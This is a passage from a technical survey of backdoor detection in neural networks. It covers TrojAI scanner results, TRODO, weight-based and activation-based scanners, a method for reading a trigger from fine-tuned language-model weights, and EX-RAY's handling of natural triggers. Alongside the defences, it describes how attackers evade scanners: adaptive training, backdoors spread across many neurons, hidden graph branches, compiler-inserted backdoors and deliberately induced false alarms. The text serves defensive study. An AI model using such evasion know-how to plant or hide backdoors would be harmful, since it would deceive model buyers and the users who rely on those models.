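The first part used question-answering models from August 2023. TrojAI measured performance on clean and triggered questions by the F1 score, which measures overlap between the model's answer and the desired one. Official backdoored models had to score above 0.75 on both. The rejected models scored above 0.75 on clean questions, but most scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered ones, and none scored above 0.6.

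The testers ran every scanner the teams had submitted up to March 2024. They compared each scanner's ROC-AUC on the official backdoored models and on the unreliable ones, using the same clean models both times. The median drop was less than 0.05. Reese and colleagues call this somewhat surprising, because they had expected unreliable backdoors to leave weaker signs. The scanners that did best on the official models did not lose noticeably more than the others, which suggests that they had not simply adapted to reliable backdoors.

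The second part used large language models from April 2024 and gave a different result. Official models had to produce the target on more than 95% of triggered inputs for each of their triggers. The testers looked for models in which every trigger fell below that level, and found only 12 that also did well enough on a general knowledge test. Four teams had reached a perfect ROC-AUC on the official models. When the testers ran the best scanner from each of these teams, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

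The difference between the two parts may come from the kind of model, the scanners or the small number of language models. The second group is also a weak test of very unreliable backdoors, because it could include triggers that worked 94% of the time. The results show that a scanner can detect every reliable backdoor and still be seriously weak against less reliable ones. They don't establish how much, in general, an attacker must lower a backdoor's success rate to avoid detection.

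### Looking for side effects

If implanting also changes a model's behaviour on inputs without the trigger, a scanner can look for those changes without having to find the trigger. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) describes a scanner called TRODO that is based on this idea. An out-of-distribution sample is an input unlike those the model was trained to handle, such as a picture of a fish for a model that classifies digits. A good classifier should have little confidence in any label for such an input.

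Mirzaei and colleagues argue that a backdoored model overfits to its trigger, and that this distorts the model's boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The distortion creates "blind spots", where the model confidently assigns a normal label to an unfamiliar picture. In a preliminary test, they added known triggers to unfamiliar inputs, including random noise, and the backdoored models became much more confident than clean ones. The trigger is unknown during a scan, so their scanner, TRODO, searches for blind spots from many starting pictures.

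TRODO first makes a set of unfamiliar pictures. If the buyer has some clean pictures, it distorts them so heavily that they no longer show a recognisable object, though they keep some visual features. If the buyer has none, a version called TRODO-Zero uses distorted pictures from a public collection.

For each picture, TRODO records the highest probability that the model gives to any label. It then follows the gradient to make a small change to the picture that raises this probability, whichever label it belongs to. The average rise over all the pictures is the model's score. Because TRODO does not search for a particular target, it needs no separate run for each label or pair of labels.

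A model with ten labels might give each a probability of about 0.1 on an unfamiliar picture. Changing the picture by the same small amount might raise the highest probability to 0.5 in a clean model and 0.8 in a backdoored one, rises of about 0.4 and 0.7. TRODO uses a separate clean model to set the size of the permitted change and the threshold for an alarm. By default, it permits just enough change to raise the clean model's average confidence to 0.5.

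Mirzaei and colleagues tested TRODO and TRODO-Zero against eight attacks on five datasets of digits, small colour pictures, traffic signs and faces. Each test set contained 160 clean and 160 backdoored models. When all triggered inputs had the same target, TRODO's accuracy averaged 90.7% and TRODO-Zero's 79.4%. Among earlier scanners, MM-BD did best at 79.3%, while K-Arm averaged 65.0%. When each class had its own target, TRODO averaged 87.5%, TRODO-Zero 79.2% and the best earlier scanner, UMD, 76.1%.

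TRODO also scored 87.3% and about 86% in these two settings when the attackers had used adversarial training, which makes a model resistant to small, deliberate changes to its inputs. This training hides many of the signs that older scanners use. But it protects a model mainly on familiar inputs, and Mirzaei and colleagues argue that the blind spots on unfamiliar inputs remain.

Some of the comparisons with older scanners look odd, so the lead over them may be exaggerated. Neural Cleanse was only 23.1% accurate when each class had its own target, although calling every model clean would have scored 50%. Its outlier test is not suited to this kind of backdoor, but that should only lower its accuracy towards 50%.

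The results on TrojAI's image models are less favourable to TRODO but more informative, because another organisation made the models. Mirzaei and colleagues ran both TRODO and K-Arm on five sets of these models. TRODO's accuracy ranged from 77.2% to 86.2%, and K-Arm's from 76.0% to 91.3%. K-Arm was more accurate on three of the five sets. TRODO was faster on all of them, taking about 2 to 3 minutes per model, compared with about 4 to 29 for K-Arm. On a sixth set, from a later round, TRODO's accuracy was only 61.3%. TRODO's speed is an advantage for a first check of many models, but these figures do not show that it is clearly more accurate than trigger inversion.

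TRODO's accuracy also depends on which unfamiliar pictures it starts from. For small colour pictures in ten classes, its accuracy was 96.8% when the starting pictures came from a similar collection of photographs and 78.7% when they were pictures of clothing. For handwritten digits, it was 94.6% with clothing and 70.9% with photographs. The method works best with pictures that share features with the training data but do not belong to it, so a buyer who knows little about the training data may not be able to choose well.

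It is also sensitive to the confidence level used to set the permitted change. Lowering the level from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced accuracy on digits from 91.2% to 74.8%. The default of 0.5 was the best of seven values on four of the five datasets, but a buyer would need a collection of test models to check whether it suited another kind of model.

An attacker who knows about TRODO can try to remove the side effects. Mirzaei and colleagues trained backdoored models to reduce the confidence gap the scanner measures. This lowered TRODO's average accuracy only from 90.7% to 87.1% when all triggered inputs had the same target, but from 87.5% to 75.9% when each class had its own target. They credit the random distortions for this resistance, since the attacker cannot prepare the model for every unfamiliar picture the scanner might generate.

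Their theory suggests that a fainter trigger and fewer triggered training examples could also weaken the signal. For two very simple kinds of network, they prove that the sensitivity to small changes grows at least in proportion to both the share of triggered training examples and the size of the trigger, so the guaranteed minimum is lower for such a backdoor. TSA goes further by also keeping the model's outputs on inputs without the trigger close to those of a clean model. Neither TSA nor GRASP was among the eight attacks in TRODO's main test, so its accuracy there does not show how well a search for side effects works against backdoors designed to leave few of them.

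## What implanting leaves in weights and activations

Weight analysis examines only the suspect model's weights, while TRODO and the trigger searches run the model on inputs. Implanting a backdoor changes some of the weights, and a scanner can try to recognise the change by comparing them with the weights of models known to be clean or backdoored. This requires no clean images and no guess about the trigger's shape, so a complex trigger alone does not protect the attacker.

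### Statistics of the weights

A network stores its weights in large tables, usually several per layer. Reese and colleagues describe a scanner by the TrojAI team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) that reduces each table to a short list of statistics. These include the smallest and largest weight, the mean, the spread and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different combinations of its inputs. A classifier, such as a random forest, learns from labelled example models which values indicate a backdoor, then estimates the probability that a new model has one.

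Statistics such as means, extremes and singular values are useful here because they don't depend on the order of the neurons in a layer, which is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons and rewiring the next layer to match moves many weights to new places in the file but leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

Another TrojAI team, from the University of California San Diego, looks only at the last layer, where each label has its own row of weights. A universal trigger has to make the network give pictures of every class the target label, so the target's row must respond to a much wider range of features than the other rows. Because these features are never negative in most common networks, the target's row ends up with unusually many positive weights.

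The team adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the two largest sums by the range of all the sums. If the rows of a six-label model add up to 10, 11, 11, 12, 13 and 25, the gap is 12 and the range is 15, so *Q* is 0.8. If the largest sum were 14 instead, *Q* would be 0.25. A class-conditional trigger should be harder to find this way, because the target's row then has to accept the features of only one other class.

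### A linear classifier on the weights themselves

A third method skips the statistics and uses the weights directly. It calculates the probability that a model is backdoored as

*1 / (1 + e^−(c₁θ₁ + c₂θ₂ + … + b))*

where the *θ*s are weights from the model and the *c*s and *b* are numbers that the classifier learned from example models. A model has far too many weights to use them all, so the method first picks the 25 tables that best separate the clean examples from the backdoored ones. Within those tables, it keeps the 1,000 weights that are most informative on their own.

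It also subtracts the weights of a reference model, such as the public model that the examples started from. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in the public model, 0.501 in a clean model made from it and 0.508 in a backdoored one. The raw values differ by less than 2%, but the changes from the public model, 0.001 and 0.008, are easy to tell apart.

The table compares both methods with the best trigger inversion scanner in the same TrojAI rounds. A dash means Reese and colleagues list no result.

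| Kind of model | Weight statistics (ICSI) | Linear classifier | Best trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware detectors, 2022 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
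| Reinforcement learning agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors, 2023 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, 2024 | 0.72 | – | 0.71 |

In most of these rounds, weight analysis did about as well as trigger inversion, and on the image classifiers it did much better. On the 2023 object detectors, however, its linear classifier did no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues suggest that the variety of triggers in that round may have left inconsistent traces in the weights. The classifier was also trained on only 121 models of three architectures.

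Results also varied widely between teams. On the image classifiers, SRI's weight scanner scored 0.68, while the linear classifier scored 0.99. On the PDF malware detectors, SRI's two versions scored 0.67 and 0.80, compared with 0.99 for ICSI's statistics.

### Fast, but only with the right reference models

In six of its seven rounds, ICSI's scanner took between 9 and 50 minutes to examine all the test models. It took about 34 hours for the 2023 object detectors, because the team calculated singular values for many large matrices. Trigger inversion, which repeats a search for every label, often needs several minutes for a single model. Weight analysis calculates its statistics once and passes them to the classifier.

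Most of the effort goes into collecting or training the example models beforehand. They have to resemble the suspect model, because ordinary weights differ between architectures and tasks. A classifier trained on one kind of network may flag another kind simply because its weights are different.

Weight analysis works best when the suspect model and the example models all come from the same starting model. Reese and colleagues consider it realistic that an attacker would download a popular model, fine-tune it to add a backdoor and upload it again under a similar name. A buyer who knows which model was the original can then examine only what the fine-tuning changed. Models trained from scratch start from different random weights and may arrive at very different solutions. TrojAI's organisers trained models from scratch whenever they could, partly because this made the scanners' task harder.

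Sorting the weights in each table by size makes models trained from scratch easier to compare, because the order of their neurons no longer matters. It raised the linear classifier's ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit classifiers from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic-sign classifiers, though each test used only about 25 models at a time. Sorting made detection worse on TrojAI's fine-tuned image classifiers, where the neurons were already in matching order and their positions carried information. On one of the three architectures in that round, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

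The linear method can sometimes detect a backdoor in a suspect model even when its trigger differs from the one in the example models. In a test on small classifiers of clothing pictures, the method learned from models with one trigger, a checkerboard or a watermark, and reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.99 on models with the other. The test covered only two patterns in two small networks, but the result is an advantage over BEAGLE, whose scanners found almost nothing when the kind of trigger changed.

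A high score from a weight scanner is also weaker evidence than a reconstructed trigger. A buyer can stamp a trigger on pictures and watch the labels change, but a statistical score gives the vendor or a court nothing to check. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to screen many models quickly and trigger inversion to examine the suspicious ones.

### Why the signal fades in large models

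An attacker who spreads a backdoor over more weights can change each of them less. Suppose the backdoor has to raise the target's score by 10, and each changed weight contributes in proportion to its change. If the attacker changes 100 weights, each might have to change by 0.1, but with 10,000 weights, a change of 0.001 in each is enough. If ordinary weights in the same layer vary by about 0.05 from one clean model to the next, only the changes of 0.1 stand out.

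Spare capacity also depends on the task. A large network trained on an easy problem has many weights that hardly affect its normal performance, so it has room for other functions that would not fit in a small network that needs nearly all its weights for a hard problem.

Reese and colleagues report that, with the dataset and trigger type fixed, detection was less accurate on larger models. They caution that size may not be the only cause. Larger models give the classifier more statistics to learn from, so it needs more examples to avoid picking up accidental patterns, and the networks also differed in architecture. The trend is similar in language models. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) cites a weights-only detector whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on 1.5-billion-parameter models to 0.65 on 7-billion-parameter models.

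### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's own method tries to identify the trigger itself, which would give a buyer something to test. The method doesn't run the suspect model, but the buyer needs a copy of it, along with the public base model it came from and a few clean models fine-tuned from the same base. Five clean models are enough, and they don't have to be trained on the same task.

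A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model handles as one unit. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a certain token, the weights that read this token in the early layers should have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens. Let Δ*W* be the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted reference model in one table, and let *x(k)* be the list of numbers that represents token *k* at that layer. The method calculates

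*σ(k) = size of ΔW · x(k)*

for every token in the vocabulary. A large *σ(k)* means that the fine-tuning strongly changed how the layer responds to the token.

This ranking is useless on its own, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens most. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range,

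*z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)*

where *μ(k)* and *s(k)* are the average and standard deviation of the token's score in comparisons between clean models. Suppose "the" scores 9.0 and "ledger" scores 3.0. If clean models average 8.8 for "the", with a standard deviation of 0.5, its *z* is only 0.4. If they average 1.0 for "ledger", with a standard deviation of 0.2, its *z* is 10. The method takes each token's highest *z* over several early layers and reports the token at the top of the list.

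The test models answered questions about capital cities, and the backdoor made them agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. One trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:". The method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar's procedure identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in the small language model SmolLM2-360M and six in another, GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the procedure before inventing the triggers, so the result does not come from adjusting the method until it worked. However, the 14 models contained only six different triggers.

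When the attacker knew the method, it found the trigger in none of 16 models. In eight of them, evading the method did not weaken the backdoor, which still worked on every test prompt. A different adaptive attack also kept the method from ranking the trigger first overall, but the trigger still ranked first in at least one examined layer in each of the eight models tested. Reporting a short list of candidates might therefore help, though Khilar did not measure how many false alarms this would cause.

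The method also produced false alarms on two of six clean models until Khilar corrected for differences in how much fine-tuning had changed each model. It seems to detect a by-product of the backdoor rather than its mechanism, because resetting every examined weight to its original value left the attack success rate at 97%. All the models had at most half a billion parameters and learned one artificial task, so the result is weak evidence about large assistants.

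### Two clusters in the activations

Researchers noticed early that backdoors also leave a trace in a network's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing an input. Suppose a traffic-sign network had only two features near its output, one for the look of a speed-limit sign and one for the sticker. Clean speed-limit signs might have activations around (9, 0), and stop signs with the sticker around (1, 12). The network labels both groups "speed limit", but their activations form two separate clusters.

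Several early defences used this separation to filter training data. They trained a network on the suspicious data, collected the activations of all examples that shared a label, and checked whether these formed one cluster or two. If there were two, they removed the examples in the suspicious one. Spectral Signature and Activation Clustering became standard methods of this type, and the later SCAn and SPECTRE reported nearly perfect results. FeatureRE searches a finished model for a trigger instead, but it also relies on triggered pictures lying apart from clean ones.

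Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, asked whether the separation is unavoidable. They found it in a wide range of existing attacks and discussed two likely reasons. The network may learn an excessively strong response to the trigger, because that response has to outweigh everything else in the image. It may also learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to its ordinary task, so nothing pulls the two groups together.

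Qi and colleagues then built backdoors that require the network to combine the trigger with the picture's ordinary features, so triggered pictures no longer form a separate cluster. These backdoors evaded the defences based on clustering, kept a high attack success rate and hardly reduced clean accuracy. Earlier attacks with the same aim had needed control over the training procedure, but Qi and colleagues changed only part of the training data.

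*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that finding backdoored examples is not a well-defined problem without assumptions about the data or the attack, so every defence has to assume something that an adaptive attacker can try to violate.

### Hidden in the activations, visible in the weights

Backdoors that are hard to detect in a model's activations still have to change its weights. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defences, including nine that try to repair a model by changing its weights. Most of the attacks were designed to be hard to detect in the input image or the activations.

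To find out where the backdoors were, they measured how much each neuron's output changes when the trigger appears:

*average over clean pictures x of |neuron(x) − neuron(A(x))|*

For a clean model, this number was low for all 512 neurons plotted. Backdoored models had some neurons with much higher values, even when the trigger was invisible. A buyer doesn't have the trigger, so they cannot calculate this number, but a repair method can look for such neurons indirectly. CLP, for example, uses the weights alone to estimate how sharply each neuron's output could change in response to a small change in its input, then removes the neurons with the highest estimates.

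The table shows average attack success rates on small colour images before and after repair by two groups of methods, pruning and fine-tuning. Pruning methods remove suspicious neurons. Fine-tuning methods train the model further on clean data, and most add steps against backdoors.

| Backdoor | Before repair | After pruning (4 methods) | After fine-tuning (5 methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 33.9% | 29.8% |
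| Warp (WaNet) | 99.4% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Input-aware | 97.1% | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| Style (DFST) | 100% | 28.4% | 9.2% |
| Adap-Blend, by Qi and colleagues | 99.7% | 66.1% | 33.3% |

The backdoor triggered by an almost invisible warp was much easier to remove than the one triggered by a plain patch. Xu and colleagues suggest that a trigger that barely changes the pixels needs a stronger response inside the network, which makes the responsible neurons more prominent. A less visible trigger can therefore make the backdoor easier to find in the weights.

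On these pictures, each of the 12 attacks failed against at least one of the nine repair methods, where failure means an attack success rate below 60%. One fine-tuning method, FT-SAM, reduced every attack's success rate to 24% or less. CLP, however, left the Adap-Blend attack at 99.6%, and RNP, a pruning method, reduced it to 1.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 78.6%.

The finding did not fully hold for larger photographs in 200 classes. Xu and colleagues tried three of the repair methods there, and the AdvDoor attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time after each one. FT-SAM barely affected the success rate, leaving it at 98.9%.

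These experiments also measure repair, not detection. A repair method changes every model it receives, so its success shows that a trace exists in the weights but does not help a buyer determine whether a given model has a backdoor. A buyer who only wants a safe model might repair every download instead of scanning it, but this would reduce accuracy somewhat and might not remove a backdoor.

Xu and colleagues also designed an attack, Grond, that spreads the backdoor over many neurons so that none stands out. On the small colour pictures, its average success rate was still 91.7% after pruning and 93.4% after fine-tuning. It also evaded all five model scanners they tried, including Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN. Prominent neurons, like the clusters, are therefore a common by-product of implanting that an attacker can avoid.

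### Backdoors in the architecture

An attacker can also leave the learned weights alone and change the computation graph, which is the list of operations the model performs and the connections between them. In the simplest design, an extra branch runs beside the normal path from input to output. Fixed operations in the branch check the image for the trigger, such as a checkerboard. If the trigger is present, the branch adds a large signal that overrides the ordinary features. Otherwise, it outputs zero and the network behaves normally.

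Such a branch needs no learned weights, so it survives retraining, and weight statistics may look normal. Trigger inversion runs the whole graph, but if the branch outputs exactly zero until the trigger is nearly complete, it provides no gradient to guide the search. Childress and colleagues report that methods made for ordinary backdoors rarely deal with this kind.

Backdoors can cause harms other than wrong labels. Services often process several users' requests in one batch to save time, and Childress and colleagues describe backdoors that connect the requests within a batch. An attacker who submits one of these requests can then read or change the output that another user receives.

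For a standard network such as ResNet-18, a program can compare the delivered model's graph with the published one and list every added operation or connection for the vendor to explain. This check needs no trigger or example models, and it should expose a separate branch even if the branch never activates during testing.

Inspection is much less conclusive without a trusted version of the network for comparison. Many harmless networks contain branches and connections that skip layers, so these are not suspicious in themselves. Networks designed by automated search often have unusual wiring, which makes a malicious addition harder to recognise. An attacker can also spread the trigger check over several layers, so that each part looks like an ordinary operation and only the combination activates the backdoor.

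The inspected graph may also differ from the one that runs. Before deployment, a compiler usually translates a model into instructions for a particular chip. The ImpNet attack adds the backdoor during this translation. It leaves the original model definition and weights clean and does not change the compiled model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. A buyer would have to examine the compiled program, which is much harder to read, or compile the model with tools from a trusted source. Neither step would rule out a malicious circuit in the chip itself.

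Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a program cannot behave in certain ways, might eventually help, but it does not yet scale to large networks. There is also little data on how well any inspection method works. Childress and colleagues list TrojAI's fifteenth round as a test of backdoors in the graph. But according to Reese and colleagues, that round consisted of question-answering models, and TrojAI dealt only with backdoors in the weights. Its results therefore do not measure how often graph inspection would find a hidden branch or wrongly flag a harmless one.

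## Natural triggers and false alarms

Harmless wiring in a network's graph can resemble a hidden branch, and a harmless feature of the training data can act like a trigger. In *Ex-Ray*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) examined an ordinary photograph classifier from a public collection. A 25-by-25-pixel patch made it label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird, although nobody had planted this trigger. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak, which the classifier had learned to detect. A pattern like this in a model that nobody has tampered with is a natural trigger, and a scanner that reports it as a backdoor raises a false alarm.

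### Other causes of the same behaviour

Poor training is the simplest cause of natural triggers. If a network often confuses two signs, many pictures lie close to the border between them, and a small patch is enough to change the label. Such a network also confuses the signs without any patch, so a test on clean pictures should reveal the problem.

An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a trained model. The attacker usually calculates the alteration for one picture and keeps it too faint for people to see. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from a backdoor, which it defines by four properties: the model is accurate on clean inputs, the trigger produces the target label, the same trigger works on most of the inputs it is meant for, and people would still classify those inputs correctly. An alteration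 made for a single picture lacks the third property.

A universal adversarial patch can have all four. An attacker computes it for a model that has already been trained, as with any adversarial example, but it works on most pictures, like a sticker that triggers a planted backdoor. A scanner that inverts triggers does much the same computation, so it can find such a patch in a model that has no backdoor.

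Natural triggers often come from a learned shortcut. If nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, the model may treat grass as evidence of a cow. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* gives the example of adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else, which makes an ImageNet classifier label the picture "tennis ball". That label is not clearly wrong, since the picture now contains a tennis ball.

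### What separates a planted trigger from a natural one

By definition, someone puts a backdoor into a model on purpose, but a model file doesn't record anyone's intentions. How the behaviour arose in training is a more concrete question than intent, but a scanner doesn't have the training data, and even the data may not show whether someone planted the behaviour. In another experiment from *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, the attackers pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures and kept the correct label, "cat". The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared. An inspector would have found only correctly labelled cats in hats, which a dataset that nobody had tampered with might also contain.

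The same paper proposes a measurable property, the strength of a feature. Let *g(k)* be the model's average output on pictures with the feature when *k* training examples contain it. The strength is

*s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)*

or the effect of one more example. One more picture of a rare dog breed helps the model recognise that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes very little. The paper assumes that a backdoor trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to look for the planted one first. This is a sensible way to rank dangers, but it no longer answers the question of who caused them. It is also useless to someone who holds only a finished model. To estimate the strength of a small red square, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

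A buyer can measure a trigger's size and success rate, but can't reliably tell from either figure whether someone planted it. Tao and colleagues found a natural patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, in a widely used ImageNet classifier. It produced the target label on 93.82% of 50,000 test pictures. They compared it with a planted patch in another model, which covered 4.6% of the picture.

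### Why wider searches raise more false alarms

This problem was worse in the second TrojAI round, where many of the artificial traffic signs looked alike. In one clean model, two classes were both blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. A patch resembling one symbol made the model mistake one class for the other, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported a backdoor.

The planted polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner had to allow large triggers to find them all. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit in ABS to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. Searches for unusual transformations also produce false alarms. BEAGLE's flexible formula, for example, found effective "triggers" in clean models. In the extreme case, if a scanner replaces 80% of a picture with a picture of the target class, almost any model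 will correctly change its answer.

Having few clean images makes false alarms more likely, because a meaningless pattern can more easily work as a trigger on all of them. TrojAI's fourth round supplied 2 to 5 clean images, down from 10 to 20 in earlier rounds, and ABS's false alarms were highest in that round.

### How EX-RAY sorts the triggers

EX-RAY tests whether a trigger found by another scanner is natural. Suppose the trigger makes the model label pictures of class *V* as class *T*. A natural trigger should work by imitating the features that distinguish *T* from *V*, while a planted one should use other features. EX-RAY therefore compares the neurons responsible for the trigger's effect with those that distinguish the two classes.

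Like FeatureRE, it splits the network into two parts, *f(x) = h(g(x))*. It then looks for a mask *M* that gives each neuron in the layer between them a number from 0 to 1. For a picture *v* of class *V* and a picture *w* of class *T*, the mask must satisfy two conditions:

*h((1 − M) · g(v) + M · g(w)) = T*

*h((1 − M) · g(w) + M · g(v)) = V*

In other words, exchanging the activations of the selected neurons must exchange the labels. Exchanging the activations of all the neurons would always do this, so EX-RAY starts with a mask that selects every neuron and uses gradient descent to make the mask as small as it can. It does this over many random pairs of pictures, which gives a mask *M₁* for the two classes.

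EX-RAY next repeats the search with clean pictures of class *V* and the same pictures with the trigger. This second mask, *M₂*, contains the neurons through which the trigger works. EX-RAY calls the trigger natural if

*sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β · min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))*

where the minimum on the left is calculated neuron by neuron and β is normally 0.8.

Suppose the layer has six neurons and *M₁* is (1, 0, 1, 0.5, 0, 0), which adds up to 2.5. A trigger with the mask (1, 0, 0.8, 0.5, 0, 0.2) also adds up to 2.5. The overlap is 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.3, above the threshold of 2.0, so this trigger counts as natural. A trigger with the mask (0, 1, 0, 0.5, 1, 0) has an overlap of only 0.5, so EX-RAY treats it as planted. If every trigger found in a model is natural, EX-RAY reports the model as clean.

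The search is partly random, so two masks for the same natural difference may not overlap much. EX-RAY therefore also tries each mask in the other's place. If both still swap the labels on more than 80% of the pictures, it classifies the trigger as natural despite the small overlap.

The exchange has to work in both directions because a patch can change a label either by adding features of *T* or by suppressing features of *V*. A one-way test can miss the suppressed features. In one clean TrojAI model, the one-way masks for the classes and for a natural trigger shared a single neuron, while the two-way masks overlapped substantially.

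### What EX-RAY gains and loses

Liu and colleagues set ABS to allow fairly large triggers, so it would miss few backdoors, and used EX-RAY to remove the false alarms. The table shows the results on TrojAI's published training models.

| Round and trigger | Backdoors found by ABS | Backdoors found with EX-RAY | Clean models flagged by ABS | Clean models flagged with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
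| 2, polygon | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| 2, filter | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| 3, polygon | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| 3, filter | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| 4, polygon | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| 4, filter | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |

ABS alone was of little use with these settings. Its accuracy for polygon triggers in the fourth round was 44.2%, compared with 77.9% for calling every model clean. Adding EX-RAY raised accuracy to 85.9%. But EX-RAY also misclassified many real backdoors as natural, including 64 of the 213 filter backdoors that ABS had found in the third round. After the team tuned the settings, EX-RAY raised the ROC-AUC of ABS on TrojAI's hidden test models from 0.74 to 0.89 in the second round and from 0.55 to 0.90 in the fourth.

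EX-RAY's benefit depends on the scanner that supplies the triggers. With Neural Cleanse, EX-RAY cut false alarms from 332 to 73 among 552 clean models, but the number of backdoors found also fell, from 180 to 127. A scanner by TrojAI's SRI team already had a trained classifier to judge its triggers. With that scanner, EX-RAY cut false alarms from 17 to 9 among 158 clean models and lost one of 120 detections. EX-RAY can't recover a backdoor that the first scanner missed.

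EX-RAY also makes it practical to search for composite triggers. With a limit large enough to find them, ABS detected all five backdoored models but also flagged all 20 clean ones. EX-RAY kept all five detections and reduced the false alarms from 20 to four. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the work, reports accuracies of 80% to 88% on complex attacks, compared with 50% to 70% for three other scanners.

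Its accuracy was 82.5% on WaNet's warp and 87.5% on input-aware triggers. For each attack the team used 20 backdoored models and the same 20 clean ones, so each model accounts for 2.5 percentage points. A measured accuracy of 82.5% on 40 models is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 68% to 91%. The counts reported for WaNet add up to 41 models instead of 40, so at least one must be a misprint. These results do not show an advantage over FeatureRE, which did better on both attacks in its own tests.

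EX-RAY fails when the features that separate two classes do not match its assumption. In one clean model, two signs were so similar that almost any patch changed the model's prediction from one to the other. The patch ABS found resembled neither sign, and EX-RAY wrongly classified it as planted. In a backdoored model, the trigger was a red polygon, and the source and target classes differed mainly in border colour, red in one and white in the other. EX-RAY wrongly classified this trigger as natural.

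An attacker can cause false alarms on purpose. Liu and colleagues trained a model so that pictures with the trigger produced activations like those of the target class. In the most effective version of the attack that still left the model usable, the scanner caught the backdoor but also flagged 65% of clean models, which makes its alarms nearly useless. The attack also lowered the model's accuracy on clean pictures from 89% to 82%.

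The team later made the trigger itself resemble the target class inside the network. When the trigger covered 200 of a picture's 1,024 pixels, EX-RAY found only 65% of the backdoored models. The team considers such a large trigger less meaningful as an attack, but it could still work where nobody inspects the inputs.

### False alarms in TrojAI

TrojAI's designers needed clean models that did not look backdoored. They required high accuracy and also trained many models to resist adversarial examples, which widens the gap between classes and makes natural triggers harder to find. Reese and colleagues list 28,235 leftover models, more than the program used. Some were not accurate enough and others were surplus. Despite these precautions, the teams had to write filters to remove false alarms.

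The testers took each team's best scanner from the first 12 rounds and looked for clean models that at least half the teams had misjudged. They found 126 among 1,730, or about 7%. The share was 14% in the first and fifth rounds and only 1% in the eleventh. It was 3% in the second round, which is surprisingly low given how many false alarms ABS produced there. Perhaps the best scanners in that round already had filters such as EX-RAY.

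The testers then compared the misjudged models with 10,000 random selections of clean models from the same round. The misjudged models had often received stronger training against adversarial examples. In the fifth round, half of them were trained on the same one of 11 datasets, a collection of grocery reviews. The comparison suggests that training meant to suppress natural triggers may confuse scanners in other ways, but it cannot establish a cause, and neither pattern appeared in every round. Scanners can also misjudge a model for reasons other than a natural trigger.

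A second experiment looked directly for natural triggers. The testers optimised patches to change the labels given by the eleventh round's traffic-sign models, placing the patches either on the sign or in a corner of the picture. They ran each attack five times per model. Patches covering at least half of the sign often worked on both clean and backdoored models, because they became the most prominent thing in the picture. Patches covering 5% to 15% of the sign, about the size of the planted polygons, usually did much worse.

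Some small patches worked more than 80% of the time, but only in backdoored models, and many of them were reconstructions of the planted trigger. Among the successful patches whose source class had a planted trigger, 73% led to that trigger's target label. After the testers removed all patches that shared a source or target label with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models looked similar. A patch's content also mattered, since small patches of random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always worked less than 10% of the time.

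Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers did not distort the program's scores, because planted triggers worked nearly 100% of the time and natural ones of the same form worked less than 80% of the time. This is reasonable for the eleventh round, but that round was a poor test of whether natural triggers cause false alarms, because the scanners had commonly misjudged only one of its 108 clean models. Natural triggers in other models can also exceed 80%, as the ImageNet patch did with a success rate of 93.82%.

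A third experiment moved from patches to ordinary circumstances. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier of satellite pictures that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could then disguise a base by building a pitch on it. To search for such weaknesses, they compare the model's error rates on one class with and without some attribute:

*S = (p − p′) / √(p\* (1 − p\*) (1/n + 1/n′))*

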